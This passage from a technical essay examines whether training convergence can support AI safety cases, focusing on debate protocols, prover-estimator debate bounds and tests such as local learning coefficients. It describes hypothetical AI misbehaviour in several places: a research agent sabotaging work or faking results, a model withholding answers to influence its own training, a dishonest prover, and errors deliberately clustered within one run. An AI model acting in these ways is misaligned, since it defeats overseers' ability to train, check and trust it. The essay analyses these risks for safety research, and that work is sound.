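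Two reformulations from 2025 drop the assumption of a single minimum in other ways. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues study how the dataset affects the distribution of models produced by different random starts and batch orders. They derive influence functions as a limit of differentiating through the training steps, without assuming convexity. In *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, Kreer, Wu and colleagues sample weights near the trained ones and measure how the loss on a training example varies together with the behaviour of interest. This avoids inverting the Hessian, which may have no inverse. But the answer depends on how far from the trained weights the researcher samples, and choosing that distance again means choosing which question to ask.

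### Convergence of something other than the weights

A natural reply to Zhang and colleagues is that the weights don't need to settle, because moving through weights that all compute nearly the same function would be harmless. Lipton (2016), in *Stuck in a What?*, saw something like this in a small network that recognised handwritten digits. Its training error reached zero by the hundredth pass, and the weights kept moving through a flat region for another hundred passes.

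Zhang and colleagues propose studying the distribution of the weights over time. In the valley with $\eta=1.44$, the weight never settles, but in the long run it spends half its time at 0.447 and half at $-0.447$, and that distribution is constant. For networks with weight decay and suitable starting weights, they proved that the average change in the loss per step shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ over $n$ steps. This result is weaker than it sounds because, in a run without randomness, the changes add up to the difference between the first loss and the last, so their average goes to zero whenever the loss is bounded. Most of the proof shows that the weights stay bounded. The theorem doesn't establish how high the loss is or whether its long-run average exists.

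Chandramoorthy and colleagues study the function that the network computes rather than its weights. They assume that the loss on each example, averaged over a long training run, approaches the same value from almost any starting weights. As evidence, they trained the same image classifier from four different starts. The weights followed different paths, but the test accuracies fluctuated around the same level. They then redefined algorithmic stability, the property used to bound overfitting in the section on independent samples. The new version measures how much replacing one training example changes the long-run average loss. It limits the average gap between training and test loss even if the weights never stop moving.

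Others loosen the definition of a stationary point. For the loss $|w|$, the gradient is 1 or $-1$ everywhere except at zero, so judged by gradient size, a weight of 0.01 is no closer to stationary than a weight of 100. Goldstein stationarity, which Tran and colleagues discuss, averages the gradient over nearby points whose mean is the current point. At $w=0.01$, the gradients at $-0.04$ and 0.06 cancel, so $w$ counts as stationary at a scale of 0.05. In a ravine, this averaging cancels the steep slopes of the walls but keeps the slope of the floor, which matters for progress.

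Proofs of this kind can also replace the descent lemma with an identity that is exact even for losses that aren't smooth. If the optimiser multiplies every update by a random number from an exponential distribution with mean 1, the expected change in the loss equals the expected inner product of the next gradient with the unscaled update. When Tran and colleagues trained GPT-2 this way, the running total of the inner products closely followed the running total of the changes in loss. This identity is one of the few in their paper that remained accurate in a language model, although ordinary training doesn't include the random factor.

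The weaker notions of convergence also have drawbacks for fine-tuning. Long-run averages describe a run that has gone on until its starting point no longer affects it, and one to three passes over the data from a pre-trained checkpoint may not be enough for that. Developers also release a single checkpoint. A bad behaviour that appears in one late checkpoint out of a hundred would barely affect the average loss, but it would reach every user if that checkpoint were released.

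## Convergence as a premise in safety arguments

A developer who only wants a useful model can release whichever checkpoint does best on tests, whether or not training has converged. Convergence matters much more if the developer argues that a model is safe because of where its training ends up. The most detailed argument of this kind is about debate.

In debate training, one model answers a question and defends its answer, a second model argues against it, and a human judge (or a model that imitates one) picks the winner, which determines both models' rewards. Debate is meant for supervising models on questions that are too hard for people to judge directly. In recursive debate, the first model splits its argument into subclaims, the debaters pick one of these and split it again, and the judge rules only on the small claim at the end. Designers try to choose rules that give honest answers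 the highest reward when both models play as well as they can.

### A safety case for debate

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by faking results. The agent works in a sealed datacentre for about 12 hours and sends out something like a research paper, after which the developers reset the datacentre. The case needs five premises about training:

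- Models that play the debate game almost optimally exist and need only a realistic amount of computing power.
- Training has reached a local equilibrium, where neither model can gain by changing its weights slightly.
- This local equilibrium is approximately global, so neither model could gain much by any change.
- At a global equilibrium, nearly all the answers are correct.
- The error rate stays low in deployment because training continues.

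Buhl and colleagues want a mathematical proof that good players exist. They ask for one in which the attacking model needs at most a polynomial factor more computing power than the defending model, because older proofs about debate assumed that the debaters had unlimited computing power.

They would accept diminishing returns from further training and outputs that look roughly reasonable as evidence of a local equilibrium. Both could also occur when training plateaus because good responses are rare.

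The step from local to global has the weakest support. Buhl and colleagues note that fast algorithms exist for tabular games of this type, but debate between language models isn't tabular. Training might also take very long, because a model can know something from experience that only an enormous tree of arguments would justify. Gradient descent could get stuck in a local minimum, as the one-weight policy did in the section on convexity, and Buhl and colleagues admit they have no good evidence that it won't. They guess that the most likely obstacle is a model that influences its own training, for instance by withholding answers that training would reinforce, and they don't yet know how to rule this out.

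To argue that debate rewards correct answers, Buhl and colleagues compare it with an imaginary procedure that expands every argument and counterargument and asks the judge about every branch. Debate must give nearly the same answers as this procedure, and the procedure's answers must be correct. The second requirement could fail in several ways. Deductive arguments may not capture research taste. A debater could use a term in different senses in different branches, and a judge who sees only one branch wouldn't notice. Judges may share biases, and nobody knows how much bias is tolerable. Small errors in subclaims must also not change the conclusion, but Buhl and colleagues leave the space for evidence of this blank.

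To support the last premise, developers keep running debates about the agent's actions during deployment and retrain it at regular intervals. This deals with shifting data only if the agent can't do much harm between updates, so developers also have to show that the setting is low-stakes.

### Minimum and equilibrium

AISI asks in its research agenda whether learning theory offers a way to detect that a model is at a local minimum. But a local minimum is defined for a single loss function, and debate has two learners with opposing goals.

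Suppose a writer hides a flaw in the first or second half of an essay, and a reviewer has time to check only one half. The reviewer gains 1 if they find the flaw and loses 1 if they miss it, and the writer's payoff is the opposite. Let $x$ be the probability that the writer picks the first half minus the probability that they pick the second, and let $y$ be the same difference for the reviewer. The reviewer's average payoff is then $xy$. At the equilibrium $x=y=0$, both choose at random and neither can gain by changing alone. If both learn by gradient steps, then

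$$x_{t+1}=x_t-\eta\,y_t,\qquad y_{t+1}=y_t+\eta\,x_t$$

Suppose the writer starts by putting the flaw in the first half 75% of the time, and the reviewer picks a half at random. The reviewer learns to favour the first half, the writer moves the flaw to the second, the reviewer follows, and the cycle repeats. With very small steps, they circle the equilibrium at a constant distance. With a learning rate of 0.1, each step increases the distance by 0.5%, and after about 140 steps the circle is wide enough for the probabilities to reach 0 and 1.

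The descent lemma doesn't help here, because there is no single loss that both players' steps reduce. The equilibrium is a saddle of the payoff $xy$, the kind of point that gradient descent on one loss almost always avoids.

The averages do settle, since $x$ and $y$ both average zero over a full circle. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier analyses of debate that guarantee this kind of convergence, in which play averaged over time converges to an equilibrium. But if a developer releases one checkpoint, its writer may pick the first half 75% of the time. The developer could instead save many checkpoints and draw one at random for each question. Averaging their weights wouldn't have the same effect, because a deep network's outputs aren't linear in its weights.

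A penalty can make the players converge. If each player's penalty is $\mu/2$ times the square of their own variable, $x$ or $y$, gradient play reaches the equilibrium whenever $\eta<2\mu/(1+\mu^2)$. The limit on $\eta$ is about 0.2 when $\mu=0.1$, and zero without a penalty. AISI asks whether debate training has a critical learning rate that guarantees convergence to an honest equilibrium, and knows of no earlier work on this. In debate between language models, the KL penalty might have a similar stabilizing effect.

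Giving the players different roles also helps. In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a strategy and a follower then plays the best response. If the writer leads, the reviewer always checks the likelier half, and the writer's expected loss is $|x|$. Gradient descent on this single function gets within one step of its minimum at zero. However, the reviewer has to be retrained to a nearly best response after every change in the writer.

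Experiments use approximations that take less compute. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) trains a verifier to judge solutions that other models have rewritten, some faithfully and some deceptively. It alternates between training the rewriters and training the verifier, and restarts each from its base model every time. In the essay game, the same procedure would cycle forever if every phase found an exact best response to the latest opponent.

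### Prover-estimator debate

Buhl and colleagues were counting on a proof that Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues later published in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). The proof deals with obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that neither debater can find. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a number is prime when it is really the product of two huge primes. The debater divides the possible factors into intervals and claims that no interval contains a factor. A quick test shows both debaters that the number isn't prime, so they know that one of the subclaims is false, but neither can work out which. In older recursive debates, the honest debater lost because it had to point to the false subclaim and couldn't.

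In the new protocol, a prover splits the claim into subclaims and an estimator assigns probabilities to them. The prover then picks one subclaim to examine further and bets that the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low. If neither model can locate the flaw, the estimator can spread the probability of error evenly across the subclaims, and the prover gains little by betting against any of them.

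The proof requires that honest arguments be stable. A step in an argument is $\rho$-stable if an error probability of $\delta$ in each subclaim causes an error probability of at most $\rho\delta$ in the conclusion. If the conclusion needs all four of its subclaims, a 1% error in each can add up to 4%, so $\rho=4$. If all four are true but any three would be enough, the conclusion is wrong only if there are errors in at least two subclaims. This can happen at most 2% of the time, so $\rho=2$.

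Let $d$ be the depth of the recursion and $P$ the share of questions that the prover answers correctly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for every prover there is an estimator that keeps the prover's average payoff $v$ low:

$$v\;\le\;\frac{P}{\rho^{\,d+1}}+\kappa$$

Giving the estimator more computing power can reduce the error $\kappa$. An honest prover with stable arguments that it can back up earns at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ against any estimator. Therefore, at every approximate Stackelberg equilibrium with the prover as leader, the prover answers more than a fraction $1-5\varepsilon$ of questions correctly.

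With $\rho=2$, $d=5$ and $\varepsilon=1\%$, so that $\rho^{d+1}=64$, the theorem guarantees that the equilibrium prover is right more than 95% of the time, but only under strict conditions. Some available prover must be able to answer the question and all its subclaims correctly in all but about one in 6,400 cases, and its arguments must be stable just as often. Both players must also be within 0.00016 of their best possible payoff, when a single reward can be as large as 1. If payoffs vary by about 1 between debates, estimating an average to that precision takes some 40 million debates. With four subclaims per round and questions of 1,000 bits, the bound on the estimator's size is around $10^{16}$ operations, ignoring constants, and each operation may involve a call to the prover. A trained network might need far fewer operations, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

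Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend training with standard methods that converge to Stackelberg equilibria, but they assume this convergence for neural networks rather than proving it. Their proof builds the estimator by gradient descent, but every step uses the true answers, which take exponential computing power to obtain, so in their words the algorithm "cannot be run". The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but not that training can find it. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, another part of the institute's agenda, suggests that the exponential time is probably unavoidable and calls for a proof or a counterexample.

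The main theorem in an earlier preprint was also wrong because of how it defined stability. The July 2026 version corrects this by using each subclaim's own probability instead of its probability conditional on the others. A safety case that cited the earlier version would have relied on a faulty proof.

The bound on the prover's payoff shows whose convergence matters most for safety. It holds for every prover, including a badly trained one, but only against a good estimator. If the trained estimator is within $\alpha$ of its best response, then

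$$P\;\ge\;\rho^{\,d+1}\,(v-\kappa-\alpha)$$

If $\kappa=0.01/64$ in the example above and the prover earns the honest payoff of 1/64, the prover is right on at least $99\%-64\alpha$ of the questions. This bound is 92.6% when $\alpha=0.001$ and 67% when $\alpha=0.005$. When $\alpha$ is above 0.0155, the bound is negative and guarantees nothing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that a developer can tell from the prover's payoff whether training has succeeded. This works only if the estimator is well trained, because a dishonest prover can also earn a high payoff against a weak estimator.

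### Random errors and chosen errors

Like the regret bound for online training, these theorems limit only the average error rate, even at a perfect equilibrium. Suppose a system errs in 0.1% of a million actions, and three errors in a row would cause serious harm. If the errors are independent, the expected number of such runs is about 0.001. But a system that could choose when to make its 1,000 errors could cause the harm up to 333 times.

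Buhl and colleagues therefore assume the worst about every error, and argue that sabotage would take more errors than the agent can make in one run. Suppose sabotage takes ten bad actions in a run of 1,000. With independent errors at a rate of 0.1%, this would happen about once in nine million runs. But the error rate would also average 0.1% if 999 out of a thousand runs were perfect and every action in the remaining run was bad. Resetting the datacentre stops errors from accumulating across runs, but doesn't stop them from clustering in one. The argument needs a limit on errors in each run, which an average over all runs doesn't provide.

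Continued training has its own cost. If one decision can do at most $U$ of damage and developers retrain after every $k$ decisions, Buhl and colleagues' bound on the total damage over $T$ decisions is of order

$$Uk\sqrt T+U\varepsilon T$$

With $k=10$, a million decisions and $\varepsilon=0.1\%$, the two terms are $10{,}000\,U$ and $1{,}000\,U$, ignoring constants. The delay in retraining could therefore do more damage than the errors that remain at equilibrium.

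Repeated checks have the same problem with independence. In the safety case, a checker model debates the agent's paper several times, and developers use the paper only if it passes every time. If a false paper passes one debate with probability 10%, it passes three independent debates with probability 0.1%. But if it passes because the judges share a blind spot, it may be as likely to pass all three as to pass one. UK AISI lists the independence of evidence as an open problem and notes that human biases are highly correlated between judges and over time.

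Buhl and colleagues expect random errors by the judge to cancel out during training. Lechner and colleagues give reasons for caution by studying debaters who don't know in advance how the judge decides and have to learn it from the verdicts. They construct problems in which the debaters can keep to at most $d$ mistakes with a reliable judge, but $k$ wrong verdicts can cause a number of mistakes proportional to $kd$. In ordinary online learning, $k$ wrong labels cause about $k$ mistakes plus smaller terms. Ignoring constants, $d=10$ and $k=1{,}000$ give roughly 10,000 mistakes in their problems and 1,100 in ordinary online learning.

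That result is a worst case, because the wrong verdicts arrive when they do the most damage. In another of their examples, the wrong verdicts fall at random. With a reliable judge, the debaters can keep their expected number of mistakes below nine, however long they play. If a third of the verdicts are wrong, no strategy beats guessing. Most judges are presumably more accurate than that, and the example is artificial, but it shows that judging errors can be harmful even when they are random.

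### Tests of convergence

Developers usually first check whether the reward curve has flattened. In debate, a flat curve is weak evidence of convergence, because one model's gain is the other's loss. If both improve at the same rate, the win rate doesn't change. In the essay game, the reviewer finds the flaw 50% of the time on average over each circle, the same as at equilibrium.

A curve can be flat even when the prover is making a permanent mistake. In one of Lechner and colleagues' examples, the debaters face the same yes-or-no question in every round, and the prover chooses an answer and one of two arguments. If it uses the good argument, the judge always gives the correct verdict. If it uses the bad one, the judge repeats whatever the opponent says, so an opponent that always agrees with the prover lets it win with a wrong answer. Against such an opponent, the prover loses at most 1.5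 debates on average and wins all the rest, but there is at least a one in four chance that it gives the wrong answer forever. The two debaters aren't at equilibrium, since the opponent would do better by contradicting the prover.

A better test is therefore to freeze the prover and train its opponent further, which Buhl and colleagues list as a possible check. If the prover's payoff hardly falls, its opponent was probably already close to its best response. This test would detect the agreeable opponent straight away. It also returns the problem to a single learner with a single loss. But the opponent could get stuck in a local minimum too, so failing to find a better response doesn't prove that none exists.

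Another idea is to test for convergence by perturbing the weights. In *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, a talk about the institute's plans, Pfau asks whether there is a natural set of directions in which to perturb a model, such that stable performance under those perturbations would be better evidence of convergence than a flat loss curve. Random directions wouldn't work well, because if only one direction improves a model with a billion weights, a random perturbation typically has only about 0.003% of its length in that direction. Pfau says such results are still far off.

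He suggests that these directions may come from singular learning theory, a theory of Bayesian learning in models whose minima needn't be isolated points. Its central quantity is the local learning coefficient (LLC), written $\lambda$. Near a minimum, the volume of weights whose loss is within $\delta$ of the lowest value shrinks like $\delta^\lambda$, apart from logarithmic factors. The coefficient is 1/2 for the loss $w^2$ and 1/4 for the flatter $w^4$. A quadratic bowl in two dimensions has $\lambda=1$, but the one-number LoRA with loss $(ab-1)^2$ has $\lambda=1/2$ because its minima form a curve.

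Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, describe the usual way to estimate the LLC. One samples weights $w$ near the trained weights $w_0$, with a preference for those with a low loss, and compares the average loss $L_n$ on $n$ examples:

$$\hat\lambda=\frac{n}{\log n}\Big(\mathbb E\big[L_n(w)\big]-L_n(w_0)\Big)$$

The definition assumes that $w_0$ is a local minimum, so the estimate can't establish this. A clearly negative estimate can refute it, because it means that nearby weights have a lower loss on average. A positive estimate is only weak evidence that $w_0$ is a minimum. If the loss curves upwards in 1,000 directions, these contribute about 500 to the estimate, which would stay positive even if a downward slope in one other direction contributed $-100$. The estimate also can't show whether a better minimum exists far away, because it only measures the loss near $w_0$.

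The theory behind the estimate assumes independent examples, a very large dataset and samples from the correct distribution. Existing guarantees for the samplers also assume a limit on how fast the gradient can grow. Hitchcock and Hoogland prove that this assumption fails even for deep linear networks, which have no non-linear functions between their layers. With two layers, the loss is a polynomial of degree four, so its gradient can grow like the cube of the weights. They nevertheless found that samplers could extract useful information from deep linear networks with up to about 100 million weights, for which the exact LLC is known.

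Most other networks have no known exact value to compare with. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) reports that the sampler needed tuning to be numerically stable, with step sizes from 0.00001 to 0.003 across experiments. In a safety case, the developer would have to fix these settings in advance. Otherwise, they could tune the test until it gave the answer they wanted.

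*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to reinforcement learning by replacing the loss with the policy's regret. It assumes that the model can represent an optimal policy and that responses are independent given the policies that produced them. In real training, though, each policy depends on the earlier responses.

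An experiment tested the theory on an agent that looks for cheese in a small grid, where the cheese is in the top-left corner in about a third of episodes. The agent first learned to move up or left at random, then to head for the corner, passing through the cheese on the way if it could, and finally to go straight to the cheese. At each transition, regret fell sharply and the estimated local learning coefficient (LLC) rose. An observer who stopped at the first or second stage could have mistaken a plateau for convergence. The experiment has one learner in a fixed environment, so it doesn't test convergence in a game.

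These results make progress on measuring the shape of a loss near the trained weights. AISI asked in 2025 for a reliable test of whether a large language model is at a local minimum, and none of these results provides one. Even a perfect test would show only that one debater can't gain by a small change while the other stays fixed.

### What such a guarantee adds to a safety case

Some researchers doubt that the theory is close enough to practice to be of much use. Lechner and colleagues object that earlier work on debate mostly analyses a game with a known judge and leaves out how the debaters learn to play it. They also argue that AI systems will probably surpass people by learning facts about the world, whereas many of the proofs assume an advantage in solving the worst cases of hard computational problems. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) still assumes debaters with unlimited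 computing power and leaves open whether real language models would behave as it predicts. In experiments that Buhl and colleagues review, debate helped judges when the debaters had information that the judges lacked, but this benefit hasn't carried over to cases where the debaters had little or no extra information.

Buhl and colleagues accept that their argument isn't strong with current techniques. They see it as part of a larger case that would also include tests of behaviour and evidence about the model's internals, so that independent arguments could make up for each other's flaws. Pfau presents the argument as a compromise between testing, which can't cover every situation in advance, and a full proof about a model's behaviour, which seems too hard.

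A second argument adds less support if it shares premises with the first. Suppose an argument has five independent premises, each 90% likely to be true, so that all five hold with probability 59%. If two such arguments have no premises in common, the probability that both fail is 17%. If they share the three premises about reaching a global equilibrium, that probability rises to 30%. A developer who already has one theorem about equilibria would therefore gain more from evidence that doesn't depend on convergence than from a second theorem of the same kind.
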